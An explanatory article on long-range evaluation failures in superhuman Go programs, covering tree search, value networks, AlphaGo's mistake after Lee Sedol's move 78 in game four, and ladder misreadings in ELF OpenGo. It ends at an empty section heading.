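# Long-range evaluation failures in superhuman Go programs

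## How Go programs evaluate a position and look ahead

Go is a two-player board game in which each side tries to surround more of the board than the other. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a program cannot search every possible sequence. Before 2015, the best programs played like good amateurs. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one, and its successors are much stronger.

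Superhuman Go programs sometimes rate a position as a comfortable win when one of their large groups of stones is already lost, even though an ordinary club player can see the loss. The loss may lie too many moves ahead for the program's search, its neural network may be unable to compute from the board whether the group is lost, or such positions may have been rare in training. Distinguishing these explanations requires some knowledge of Go and of how a program combines a network that evaluates a position in one step with a search that tries out moves.

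### The rules

Players take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid, and Black begins. Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured. An empty point next to a stone along a grid line is a liberty of that stone, and adjacent stones of the same colour share their liberties. In the middle of the board, a lone stone has four liberties and two stones side by side have six. A player captures enemy stones by filling their last liberty, then removes them from the board. Stones with one liberty left are in atari, so the opponent can capture them on the next move. Sometimes a player can only try to save them by adding one stone at a time, each move forced, in a zigzag chase called a ladder.

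A group survives for good if it has two eyes. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that the group surrounds. Suppose White has enclosed a black group. If the group has one eye, White fills the outside liberties, then plays into the eye, which is now the last liberty, and captures the group. If it has two eyes, White can't do this, because a white stone in either eye would have no liberties, while the black group would still have one in the other eye. Most rule sets forbid such a move. A group that cannot make two eyes, connect to a living group or capture its attackers is normally dead, even if it stays on the board until the end of the game.

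When two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes, each may have to capture the other to survive, so the players count liberties. In the simplest case, if each group has four liberties, whoever moves first wins the race. If one has four and the other has five, the side with five wins even if it moves second. The arithmetic is easy, but the count has to cover all of both groups, however far they extend.

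The ko rule prevents endless repetition. If a player captures a single stone and the opponent could restore the earlier position by capturing straight back, the opponent must first play somewhere else. The opponent usually makes a threat that the player needs to answer, and can recapture once the player has answered it. A fight in one corner can therefore depend on the threats available in another.

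Under Chinese rules, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White receives a bonus for moving second, typically 7.5 points, and the half point rules out a tie. Every point one side loses goes to the other, so the death of a group covering 30 points shifts the margin by 60. By comparison, AlphaGo won its first formal game against the European champion, Fan Hui, by 2.5 points. Misjudging whether one large group will survive can therefore make a program wrong about who is winning.

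### Policy network, value network and self-play

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which was built around two neural networks. The policy network receives the board position and gives each legal move a prior, the probability before any search that the move is worth playing. The team first trained this network to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from an internet Go server. It then predicted the human's move in 57 per cent of the positions held back for testing. The value network receives the position and outputs a single number, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Adding one and halving the result converts this to a more convenient scale, a winning chance between 0 and 1.

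*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, which merges the policy and value networks into one network with two outputs and learns without human games. The 2016 program received precomputed information such as the number of liberties of each group of connected stones. AlphaGo Zero's network receives only the colour to play and the placement of the stones, now and over the preceding seven moves, so it has to compute anything else that matters, including liberties.

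The training method is self-play, which starts from random weights and repeats one cycle millions of times. The program plays a game against itself, with a search of 1,600 visits before each move. For every position in the game it stores the share of visits that each move received, π, and the eventual winner, z. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the network's value for the position, p(a) is its prior for move a, and the sum runs over all moves. The first part pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the priors towards the outcome of the search. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

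This cycle can cause the search to keep overlooking a move. If the search never visits a move, that move's π is zero, so training lowers its prior and makes later visits even less likely. To counter this, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the priors at the current position, with a weight of one quarter. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it also picks each move at random with probability proportional to its visit count. After that, it always plays the most visited move.

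The documented failures come from AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo, all of which descend from this work. ELF OpenGo is Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero, DeepMind's generalisation of AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi as well as Go. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program trained on about 20 million games and that an early version won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Leela Zero is an independent replication of the same method, run on volunteers' computers. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that David Wu's program, KataGo, overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation.

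Part of that saving came from training KataGo's network to predict the final score and who will own each point, as well as who will win. The winner is a single bit of information, and Wu points out that a network trained only on that has no direct information about which part of the board caused a loss.

### One visit of the tree search

These networks play well even without search. Silver and colleagues measured an Elo rating of 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's network when it always picked the move with the highest prior, and 5,185 for the program with search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

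The search builds a tree of positions that could arise from the current one, and each visit normally adds one position to it. In the selection step, the search starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The expansion step adds this position and stores the policy network's priors for the moves available there. In the evaluation step, the value network runs once on the new position. Finally, the search goes back up the path, adding one visit to each move's count and including the new value in its average. The 2016 AlphaGo also played a fast, crude game from the new position to the end and gave the result equal weight with the value network's output. Its designers called such a game a rollout, but Tian and colleagues use that word for the visit itself.

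Selection follows one rule throughout. At each position it takes the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N_parent / (1 + N_move)

where Q is the average of all values found so far beneath the move, for the player whose turn it is, and P is the move's prior. N_parent counts the visits that have gone on from the position through any of its moves, and N_move counts those that went through this one. The constant c sets the weight of the second term: 5 in the first AlphaGo, 1.5 in ELF OpenGo, 1.1 in KataGo. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as a move's own visits accumulate.

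When the search ends, the program plays the most visited move. Silver and colleagues preferred this to playing the move with the highest average value because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers. The match version of AlphaGo searched longer when the two criteria gave different moves.

### What averaging hides

Suppose that Black considers a move to which White has several natural replies, each leaving Black a winning chance of 0.75, and one unlikely reply that kills a large black group and leaves Black 0.05. Of 1,000 visits through Black's move, 990 continue with the natural replies and 10 with the refutation. The move's average is then

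(990 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.05) / 1,000 = 0.743

The move is worth 0.05 against a competent opponent, since White will choose the refutation. Minimax, the procedure used by classical chess programs, would return 0.05 because it gives a position the value of the best reply. The refutation lowers Black's average by less than 0.01.

There are reasons to accept this weakness. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game programs, describes minimax as trying every move because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search deliberately leaves moves out, which worked much better in Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) adds that a neural network's spurious errors tend to cancel when Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, whereas minimax carries the largest error to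 the top of the tree. But errors cancel only if they point in different directions. If the network misjudges a large group in one position, it will probably make the same mistake in nearly every position below it in the tree, and averaging won't remove the error.

The split of 990 visits to 10 occurs just after the search has found the refutation. The refutation is worth 0.95 to White and the other replies 0.25, so the selection rule sends nearly every later visit through Black's move to the refutation. Black's average drops to 0.5 after another 540 visits, though reaching 0.1 would take nearly 13,000. In practice the average does not need to fall that far, because the search shifts visits to Black's other moves as it drops.

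The lower the refutation's prior, the longer the search takes to find it. KataGo gives an unvisited move a provisional value, which is the average for the position minus a deduction of up to 0.2, and the second term of the selection rule has to make up the difference. If the other replies are all equally good and c is 1.1, a reply with a prior of 1 per cent receives its first visit after roughly 500 visits to the position, one with 0.1 per cent after about 35,000, and one with 0.01 per cent after more than three million. Visits enter the rule under a square root, so a tenfold lower prior can require up to a hundred times as many visits. These figures count only visits to the position where the refutation is available, so the whole search has to be larger still if that position lies several moves deep.

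Even then, one visit may not help, because the value network may also misjudge the position after the refutation. The reply then looks no better than its rivals, and its value does not lead the search back to it. Wu noticed this in informal tests during KataGo's development, when a good move that random noise had brought into the search could receive a poor first evaluation and then be dropped. In training games, he therefore guaranteed such moves a minimum number of visits. He also notes that when all values are equal, visits divide roughly in proportion to the priors, so the search does little more than reproduce the policy network's output.

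More visits therefore correct an error once the search reaches positions that the value network evaluates properly, or the end of the game, and the priors limit how quickly it gets there. Silver and colleagues observe that Monte Carlo tree search converges to perfect play in the limit, but with 250 moves per position and 150 moves per game, there are about 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences, so this convergence doesn't help in practice.

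### What the value network learns to predict

The value network is trained to predict the result of the whole game. In the 2016 training scheme, the reward is zero at every move except the last, and the final win or loss is the target, with no discount for how many moves remain. A position from move 20 therefore has the same label as one from move 220 of the same game, and a capture that decides the game affects the label equally whether it happens on the next move or a hundred moves later.

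The value network has no fixed limit on how many moves ahead its evaluation can account for. It relies on signs in the present position that it has learned to recognise, so it can be right about a distant consequence and wrong about a capture five moves away.

The labels are also limited because they come from games that the program played against itself. Training to minimise the squared error moves the network's predictions towards the average result of such games. Silver and colleagues say that they would ideally like the value under perfect play, but they estimate the value under their strongest policy instead. If a position contains a refutation that neither side ever finds in self-play, the wrong player will win those games, and a network that predicts the results accurately will misjudge the position.

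### The horizon effect

The idea that a program can fail because something lies just beyond the depth it searches comes from computer chess. Hans Berliner named this the "horizon effect" in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) and worked it out in detail in his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). The programs of the time searched to a fixed depth, followed up any pending captures, and then applied a formula that mainly counted the pieces. For such a program, he wrote, "reality exists in terms of the output of the static evaluation function".

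In Berliner's main example, White has a bishop under attack and the program searches three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. If the bishop retreats, a black pawn advances and traps it, and the program correctly finds that the bishop is lost. The program then finds a line in which White first pushes a pawn to attack a knight, Black takes the pawn, and the bishop retreats. The advance that traps the bishop would now be the fourth move, and the follow-up search leaves it out because it is not a capture. The program therefore evaluates the line as losing a pawn but saving the bishop. On the next turn the bishop is again in danger, and the program searches for something else to sacrifice. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six consecutive moves, going from a clear lead to a hopeless position.

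He called this the negative form. In the positive form, the program grabs a benefit too early because it counts only what happens inside the horizon. In one of his positions, White has a pawn close to promotion. White can push it at once and win a knight for it, or bring up a bishop first, after which the pawn becomes a queen and Black cannot stop it even by giving up the knight. A program with a three-move search pushes the pawn at once and wins the knight.

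Berliner did not think that searching deeper would solve the problem in general. Some programs already extended their main line by two moves, but this exposed only threats that took one move to carry out. He argued that the evaluation at the end of a line had to recognise unresolved threats, for instance by keeping a description of every danger the search had met along the way.

A value network is, in effect, trained to account for dangers beyond the point where the search stops, which makes the horizon effect harder to identify in Go. The search tree is deep along moves with high priors and shallow elsewhere. Delaying moves can still push a capture beyond the end of the search, but this causes an error only if the value network's estimate does not reflect the danger in the position where the search stops.

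### Three limits on foresight

Search depth is one limit. A search that followed only two moves from every position would reach about ten moves ahead with 1,600 visits and about sixteen with 80,000, which is roughly the number ELF OpenGo used against the professionals. Real searches go further along forced lines and less far elsewhere.

The network is also limited in what it can compute from the board in a single pass. The networks in these programs are mainly convolutional. Each layer calculates a new value for every point from the three-by-three block around it in the layer below, so information spreads by one point per layer. AlphaGo Zero's network had 39 such layers in the smaller version and 79 in the larger. Eighteen are enough to cross the board in a straight line. Following a long chain of stones around several bends takes more layers, and working out the liberties of a group that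 closes into a ring may also take more. Wu wrote of the "limited perceptual radius" of convolution and gave KataGo's network additional layers that collect averages and maxima over the whole board. These layers clearly improved the later stages of training.

The range of positions in training also limits what a network learns, so it may never learn a fact that it could represent. Self-play games contain the positions that two copies of the same program steer into, and a shape that both copies avoid will be rare in the data even if a human opponent could produce it at will.

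Different evidence bears on each limit. If the program finds the right move when it searches longer, search depth was at least part of the problem. If a network evaluates such positions correctly after training on more of them, with its design unchanged, then that design could already represent the relevant fact. If the network still fails after plenty of suitable training, that suggests a limit in the design, though even more training might have worked. The limits also interact. A refutation that seldom occurred in training tends to have a low prior, which can delay the search's first visit to it by tens of thousands of visits, so a gap in the training data can look like a search that was too shallow.

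## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, game four

Lee Sedol had already lost the match, three games to none, when the fourth game began on 13 March 2016. AlphaGo was winning this game too until move 78, when Lee played a move that it had rated as very improbable. AlphaGo chose a poor reply, and its value network kept predicting a win for several more moves. When its estimated chance of winning fell sharply, AlphaGo began making threats that were easy to answer, and it resigned after 180 moves. The poor reply and the useless threats probably have different causes.

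### The position at move 78

Lee, playing White, had been trying the same strategy since game two. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who commented on the match in English, called it amashi, in which a player takes territory first, lets the opponent build a large sphere of influence, then invades it late. The game then depends on whether the invading stones survive. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) quotes him as saying that the strategy had not worked until game four.

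Lee invaded at move 40. AlphaGo gave up four stones on the right side to keep the initiative, and by move 76 commentators thought Lee was losing.

Go players letter the columns A to T from left to right, leaving out I, and number the rows 1 to 19 from bottom to top, so K10 is the centre of the board. By move 77, Black's stones formed a loose ring around the top and upper centre. A few white stones inside it, including those at K13 and J16, did not have two eyes. If they died, Black would own most of the area and win.

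Lee played at L11, a gap in the lower edge of the ring between black stones at K11 and M11. Players call this move a wedge. It reduced the liberties of the four-stone black string containing M11 from four to three. White also had stones at N9, N10 and N11, on the string's other side. White threatened to capture part of the ring or to push through it, which would let the stones inside escape. The left side of the ring had weak points too, so Black had to stop the breakthrough without giving White time to exploit one of them.

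AlphaGo answered at K10, directly below K11. This strengthened the left side of the gap, but White's next move, M10, left the string on the right with only two liberties. Black added a stone at L12, and White pressed against it from K12. The white stones eventually broke out. According to analysis by the website Go Game Guru, Lee had taken the lead by move 92.

During the game, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had made a mistake at move 79 and had not realised it until move 87. He then explained that by "realisation" he only meant the output of the value network. NPR (2016) reported that this output was around 70 per cent at move 79 and "dived" at move 87. AlphaGo was set to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20 per cent, which happened after Lee's move 180.

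### Whether the wedge works

Professionals praised move 78 on the day it was played. Gu Li, one of China's strongest players, called it a "divine move", and American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) quotes Redmond calling it "really brilliant". By the next day, Redmond had gone through the game carefully and was convinced that the move did not work. According to Garlock, senior members of the DeepMind team had reviewed the key points with him after the game and again at breakfast, and were still trying to understand AlphaGo's mistake.

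The better reply is L10, one point to the right of AlphaGo's move. It puts the wedge in atari from below. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, apetresc (2016) asked whether White could get anything better after L10 than a ko, which Black would probably win with his many ko threats. Other members collected the professional analysis. Neither Kim Myungwan, who had commented on the game live, nor the Chinese professional Zhang Dongyue found a good continuation for White after L10. Cho Hyeyeon, another professional, wrote that the wedge failed even though it combined several weaknesses in Black's position.

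An Younggil, a professional who wrote for Go Game Guru, gave a line of 13 moves, from L10 onwards, that he considered Black's strongest. After L10, White attacks the stone at K11 from J11, and Black blocks at J10. White then pushes at G11, on the left of the ring, Black answers at F10, and White plays K12. Black's next move, G10, is critical because it protects against a cut further up at H14. White can now capture the stone at K11, but Black blocks that escape at K9 and later plays L15, inside the space White would need for eyes.

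Forum members did not settle how far behind White would be. In one variation a member relayed, White gives up the breakthrough, reduces Black's territory at the top by about 10 points and gains about 15 on the right, which leaves the game close enough to continue. Lee had expected to find something in the centre more easily. After the game he said he had looked for other moves and found none, and that the praise for this one puzzled him.

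L10 was also hard to see. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a later part of the same discussion, Solomon still thought L10 stronger than K10, but another member pointed out that An had not noticed L10 while watching the game. This surprised strong amateurs on the forum, since an atari is one of the first moves a player considers. Still, AlphaGo's mistake was one a professional could also have made, unlike the failures where a program overlooks a capture any club player would see.

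If L10 works, Black was ahead after the wedge, and the value network was right to favour Black, at 70 per cent, when AlphaGo chose its reply. The network's error was to go on favouring Black after K10. Even K10 may not have lost the game by itself, since An named Black's move 105, 26 moves later, as the final losing move. On that view, AlphaGo could still have won when it began to play badly at move 87.

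### A prior of one in 10,000

In the discussion Solomon contributed to, a member reported an interview in which Hassabis said AlphaGo had put the chance of Lee playing the wedge below 1 in 10,000. The member guessed that this figure came from the policy network. If so, it was the move's prior, and the selection rule shows how much the search would have explored the wedge before Lee played it.

Suppose that c is 1.5 and that the search has visited the position before move 78 100,000 times without trying L11. For L11, the second term of the rule, its exploration bonus, is then

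1.5 × 0.0001 × √100,000 / (1 + 0) ≈ 0.047

Whether the search tries L11 depends on the value the program assumes for an untried move. If it assumes 0.1 less than the average for White's other moves, L11 gets its first visit only after the position has had more than 450,000. If it assumes the same value as that average, visits divide roughly in proportion to the priors, and L11 gets about 10 of the 100,000. The first visit halves L11's bonus to 0.024, so the search returns to it soon only if the value network rates the resulting position well for White.

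A larger constant would not help much. With c at 5, as in the first AlphaGo, the bonus is 0.16 and the first visit comes earlier, but the share of visits proportional to the prior stays the same. AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions a second. If it had spent a minute on this position, it would have made about 3.6 million visits, and that share would have been 360. An's main line is 13 moves long, and both sides have several plausible choices at many of those moves, so a few hundred visits would hardly have been enough to work out the fight.

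David Ormerod, who also wrote for Go Game Guru, gave much the same explanation soon after the game, before any analysis from DeepMind. He attributed the mistake to a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, which can overlook an important sequence because it leaves out moves that look irrelevant.

But a low prior explains only why AlphaGo was unprepared for the wedge. If the wedge fails against L10, AlphaGo did not need to prevent it, and ranking it low was at most a small error. AlphaGo still had to find the right reply after Lee played the wedge.

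### The reply at move 79

At move 79, the search started from the position after the wedge, so it no longer used the prior for L11. Every visit went to Black's replies and their continuations. A chart posted by a forum member shows that AlphaGo spent about a minute on the move, as usual.

One suggestion was that AlphaGo's search accomplished less than usual in this minute. Monte Carlo tree search can keep the part of its tree that begins with the opponent's actual move, but that part contains almost no earlier analysis if the move was unexpected. This may have made the search shallower, but AlphaGo still had time for millions of visits. It also chose its next three moves, 81, 83 and 85, with the fight already on the board, and the value network's output did not fall until move 87.

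Another member of the forum took this delay to mean that more thought at move 79 would not have helped, because the consequences were too deep in the tree. The delay is consistent with a search that was too shallow. White's breakthrough came two moves closer with each of AlphaGo's turns, and the evaluation fell once the search or the network could detect it. But the value network was supposed to make such a deep search unnecessary. If it had detected that the ring was collapsing, the search would only have needed to reach a position a few moves after K10 to reject that reply. So an explanation based on search depth works only if the value network also misjudged those positions.

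Robert Jasiek, a German player and author of Go books, argued in the same discussion that AlphaGo does not read at all, because reading means checking every interesting or unclear move, and Monte Carlo tree search samples moves with arbitrary gaps. Another member replied that by this definition people don't read either. Jasiek's standard describes what move 79 required, since choosing between K10 and L10 meant checking White's best reply at each step. However, AlphaGo had met that standard in many other fights, including a severe attack by Lee in game three, so his argument doesn't explain why the program failed here.

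The network's reach probably did not cause the failure. DeepMind's value network had 12 convolutional layers, which could carry information 12 points across the board, and the stones involved in An's line and in the actual breakthrough lie within about 10 columns and 8 rows. AlphaGo also did not have to work out liberties, because they were part of its input. But 12 layers may still have been too few to combine all this into a correct judgement.

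Training is a more likely source of the error. In DeepMind's published design, the value network learned from 30 million games that a policy network played against itself without any search. DeepMind rated that policy network at about 3 dan amateur, the level of a strong club player. If White needs a precise sequence to break out, players of that level will often miss it, and the value network will learn to overestimate Black's chances. DeepMind had improved both networks before the match in Seoul, so the training games were probably better by then, but the same problem can occur at any level of play.

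A low prior makes the problem worse. If the program plays the wedge once in 10,000 opportunities, the training games will contain almost none of the positions that follow it. This rarity would leave the search unprepared for the wedge and make the value network unreliable after it.

### What DeepMind said about the mistake

Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who had placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, discussed move 79 in a talk at Leiden University on 29 June 2016. A viewer copied out one of his slides in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a discussion started by wineandgolover (2016). On the slide, Huang suggested two explanations, each with a question mark, and he did not choose between them. One was the horizon effect ("The answer is too deep in the tree"), and the other was a weakness of the value network ("Too few similar positions in the training set"). He also wrote on the slide that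 the latest version had fixed the problem, and he said that AlphaGo now answered move 78 correctly.

He did not explain how, but the viewer's impression was that DeepMind had mostly trained the program more. If so, and if the design stayed the same, this supports the second explanation, because the same kind of network could then learn to judge the position. But training also improves the priors, so the same number of visits can search the important lines more deeply. More training could therefore also have fixed a search that was too shallow. A single position is also a weak test, because DeepMind's team had studied this one for months, and a program can learn one position without learning to handle others like it. After the talk, someone asked how many more weaknesses of this kind AlphaGo's network had.

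Hsu (2020), summarising an interview with AlphaGo's project lead, David Silver, reports his estimate that "holes" in the program's play showed up in roughly one game in five. Hsu adds that Silver correctly predicted before the match that AlphaGo might lose one game this way. If each game independently has a one-in-five chance of exposing a hole, at least one will appear in a five-game match about two times in three, so the loss was not a freak event by DeepMind's own estimate.

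Hsu adds that removing such holes was part of the reason for developing AlphaZero. AlphaZero searches before every move of its training games, so the search can find a refutation that the network missed, and training can then correct the network. A hole can survive if the search misses the refutation too.

Ordinary measures of progress would not have revealed this blind spot. In his talk, Huang rated the version that played Lee three to four handicap stones stronger than the one that had beaten Fan Hui five months earlier, meaning the older version would have needed that many extra stones at the start for an even game. DeepMind warned in its slides that these ratings were based on self-play. Two versions that share a blind spot will seldom exploit it in each other, so one can become much stronger than the other while the blind spot remains.

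In September 2016, DeepMind published commentaries on all five games, written by Fan Hui with Gu Li and another professional, Zhou Ruiyang. Garlock (2016) notes in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* that they include the program's assessments during play. Fan (2016) writes in *Game 5*, the commentary on the last game, that the data show AlphaGo was "confused" in game four. This describes the evaluations but does not identify the cause of the confusion.

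### Later programs on the same position

Anyone can test some of these explanations by running later programs on the position for as long as they like. In early 2018, an amateur gave the position before move 78 to Leela Zero, using a network about half as deep as the smaller of AlphaGo Zero's two. Leela Zero estimated Black's chance of winning at above 80 per cent. After about five million visits, it had still not considered L11 for White. A very low prior could explain this, but so could a correct evaluation of L11 as a bad move.

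The amateur then placed the wedge on the board and had Leela Zero play Black. It answered at K10, as AlphaGo had, and its choice was the same after a million visits. It matched AlphaGo's moves until move 83, where AlphaGo had played N8. Leela Zero's top choice there was L15 for the first 1.7 million visits and then L14.

Leela Zero learned without human games, so AlphaGo's training on amateur games cannot fully explain K10. A million visits were not enough to correct the choice with Leela Zero's network, though ten million might have been.

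From move 83, the amateur let Leela Zero play both sides with two million visits per move. White resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10 per cent. Black's win fits An's judgement that K10 alone did not lose the game. But the same network also chose White's moves. If it misjudged how White could break out, it may have missed White's best continuation, so the result does not prove that Black was winning at move 83.

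A strong amateur who had studied the position recalled that several other programs had found the refutation, and suspected that even some older programs without neural networks could find it. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review by a service that analyses games with KataGo, reports that KataGo gives Black a comfortable lead in the continuation. KataGo searches in much the same way as AlphaGo and Leela Zero, so its success suggests that better networks were the main improvement. They could have helped by judging the positions after the wedge correctly, by giving the right moves higher priors, or both.

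### The weak moves from move 87 on

Ormerod described Black's moves from 87 to 101 as typical of programs based on Monte Carlo tree search. Several of them extended the four stones that AlphaGo had given up on the right, which White had put in atari with move 86. Black extended to Q9 at move 87, and White blocked at Q8. Black then extended to R9, S9 and, at move 101, T9. The string now had eight stones, and White captured all of them at move 176.

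Anders Kierulf, developer of the Go program SmartGo, explained such moves on the day of the game in *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016). He picks out moves 87 and 161 as threats that White could easily refute. Such a threat loses points or at least uses up an opportunity that might have been valuable later. In his view, AlphaGo could find White's correct answer, but its search also included lines in which White played elsewhere. The threat succeeded in those lines, and averaging them with the rest made it look better than it was.

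Suppose that Black is behind and an ordinary move leaves it a winning chance of 0.25. A threat leaves it 0.22 if White answers, because the exchange costs Black something, and 0.90 if White ignores it. If White ignores the threat in 5 per cent of the lines that the search averages, the threat appears to be worth

0.95 × 0.22 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.254

so the program prefers it to the ordinary move. White answers, Black's real chance falls to 0.22, and another threat now looks attractive for the same reason.

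The same reasoning explains why AlphaGo did not make such threats while it was ahead, when it had less to gain from an opponent's mistake. If an ordinary move leaves Black with an estimated 0.70 chance of winning, and a threat leaves 0.67 when White answers it and 0.90 when White doesn't, the weighted average for the threat is 0.68 and the program plays the ordinary move.

AlphaGo's objective contributes to this because it maximises the estimated chance of winning and ignores the margin. The program would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. When it is ahead, at worst it gives away points it doesn't need. When it is behind, losing by 5 points counts the same as losing by 50, so the objective doesn't reward keeping the game close until the opponent makes a plausible mistake. AlphaGo may instead choose a move that wins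 only if the opponent makes an absurd one.

Human players also take risks when they are losing, and a difficult trap can be their best practical chance. Lee's wedge was such a trap. It failed against the best reply, but that reply was hard to find. AlphaGo's threats had obvious answers, which the program mistakenly treated as uncertain.

A serious objection to the averaging account is that the search also uses the selection rule to choose White's moves. In the example, White loses 0.68 by ignoring the threat. If the policy network gives White's other moves a combined prior of 5 per cent and c is 1.5, the search will choose them on only about 3 of 1,000 visits, or about 11 if c is 5. The threat's average is then at most about 0.23, and the ordinary move still looks better. Once the search has examined the threat properly, averaging alone should not make it attractive.

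AlphaGo's rollouts, the fast, crude simulated games that counted for half of each evaluation in the published design, could be part of the explanation. If White must answer several threats correctly, a rollout that starts partway through the sequence may have White miss one. Kierulf similarly suspected that the value network would recognise that the exchange made Black's position worse, but that AlphaGo had no way to let the network override the simulations.

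But rollouts cannot be the only reason programs play badly when behind. ELF OpenGo does not use them, yet Jane Street, the trading firm on whose blog Wu described KataGo's progress, reports that ELF OpenGo and other programs trained like AlphaZero are poor at finding strong moves from a great disadvantage. KataGo does better because it has a secondary aim of improving the score. This supports the part of the explanation that concerns the objective. It is weaker evidence about move 87, because AlphaGo was not yet hopelessly behind. AlphaGo did not resign until move 180, so its estimated chance of winning at move 87 was probably still above 20 per cent.

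The horizon effect is another possible explanation. A threat and its answer take up two moves of every line that contains them, so a search of the same depth covers two fewer moves of the fight in the centre. The value network had rated positions from the early part of that fight at around 70 per cent. A line that begins with a threat may therefore end in a position that the network still rates highly, while a line without the threat reaches the point where White breaks out. The program would choose the threat because it pushes the breakout beyond the search depth, and it would have the same reason to make another threat on its next turn. Berliner's chess programs gave away material for several moves in a row for the same reason.

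The resemblance to the horizon effect is only partial. Berliner's programs wrongly rated the threatened piece as saved, whereas AlphaGo's evaluation had already dropped when it played move 87. Move 161 fits less well, because it came long after the fight in the centre, when there was no obvious loss left to postpone. Late in the game, AlphaGo also made threats that removed its own ko threats. Commentators objected that such moves could not have improved its chances even against a copy of itself. This is a good argument against the idea that AlphaGo was playing sensibly against the opponent it expected, but it does not rule out a search error that made the moves look useful.

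Kierulf suggested a remedy he used in SmartGo, which changes the points bonus in its internal calculations until it appears to have a good chance of winning, then plays the moves that would win under the altered score. It still loses by the adjustment if the opponent makes no mistakes, but it stays close enough to benefit from one. He doubted that this would work for AlphaGo, because its value network predicted only who would win, not by how much. He also suggested using minimax for the reply to a threat, so that the program assumes the opponent will choose the better of answering and not answering.

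Telling such moves from moves that only look bad requires AlphaGo's evaluations. In game five, AlphaGo exchanged moves 58 and 59 in the lower right and lost a group of stones. Redmond suspected that it had missed a squeeze that people learn as a pattern but that takes a long sequence to calculate from scratch. Fan also thought the exchange was foolish locally, but he found that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances had barely changed. The estimate was above 70 per cent ten moves later and 92 per cent by move 144, and AlphaGo won the game.

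## Ladders in ELF OpenGo

Ladders are a clearer test than Lee's wedge. The wedge started a fight that professionals needed days to analyse, so it is hard to judge how much of it a program should have calculated. A ladder can last 60 moves, but nearly all of them are forced, and beginners learn to work out the result. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against leading professionals but still made mistakes in ladders, and its developers tracked these mistakes throughout its training.

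### A ladder move by move

A white stone is on D4, near the lower-left corner, and black stones are on C4, D3 and E3. The white stone has two liberties, D5 and E4. Black plays D5, which leaves one, so White must extend to E4 or lose the stone. White again has two liberties, E5 and F4, and Black has to fill the correct one. If Black plays E5, White extends to F4, has three liberties and escapes. If Black plays F4, White extends to E5 and has only two liberties, E6 and F5.

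The pattern then repeats one step further along the diagonal: Black E6, White F5, Black G5, White F6. Pandanet's *Day Eight*, a lesson for beginners, advises Black to attack from the side the stones are running towards. White adds a stone every turn but never has more than two liberties. If no other stones are in the way, the chase ends in the upper-right corner, where the edge of the board leaves White with only one liberty. Black captures 30 stones on the 59th move.

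A ladder has few branches. On each turn, White has only one move that avoids immediate capture, and Black has two ways to give atari, one of which fails at once. White can also abandon the stones and play elsewhere, which is usually right if the ladder works, since each stone added to the chain is also lost.

The ladders that ELF OpenGo misjudged came from ordinary games, and composed problems can be far more complicated. *Combinatoric ladder* (2019), a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, opens with a ladder with so many branches that it might overwhelm a ladder-solving program, although the member who posted it didn't think it particularly hard for people. Another member added a composed ladder of 177 moves.

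A ladder's result depends on what stands at its far end. Suppose White already has a stone on Q16, near the upper-right corner. At move 46, White extends to Q15 and connects to that stone. The string now has three liberties, and Black cannot put it in atari. The chase also leaves Black with weak stones. For instance, White can play D6, which puts the black stones on D5 and E6 in atari together, and Black can save only one. Similar double threats exist all along the ladder, so Black can lose the game by chasing stones that escape.

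A ladder breaker can also lie beside the ladder's path. A white stone on O16 breaks the ladder because it takes a liberty from the black stone that arrives on O15, which White can then capture instead of running further. If the white stone is one point to the left, on N16, it touches none of Black's chasing stones, so the ladder works. Pandanet has a pair of beginner problems that differ in this way, with one distant stone shifted by a single line.

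White can also play a ladder breaker just before or during the chase. If the new stone also threatens something in the far corner, Black may have to capture the stone on D4 at once, and White gets a second move in that corner as compensation. A program that misreads ladders can therefore make mistakes in the opening, long before either player plays one out.

### How people read ladders

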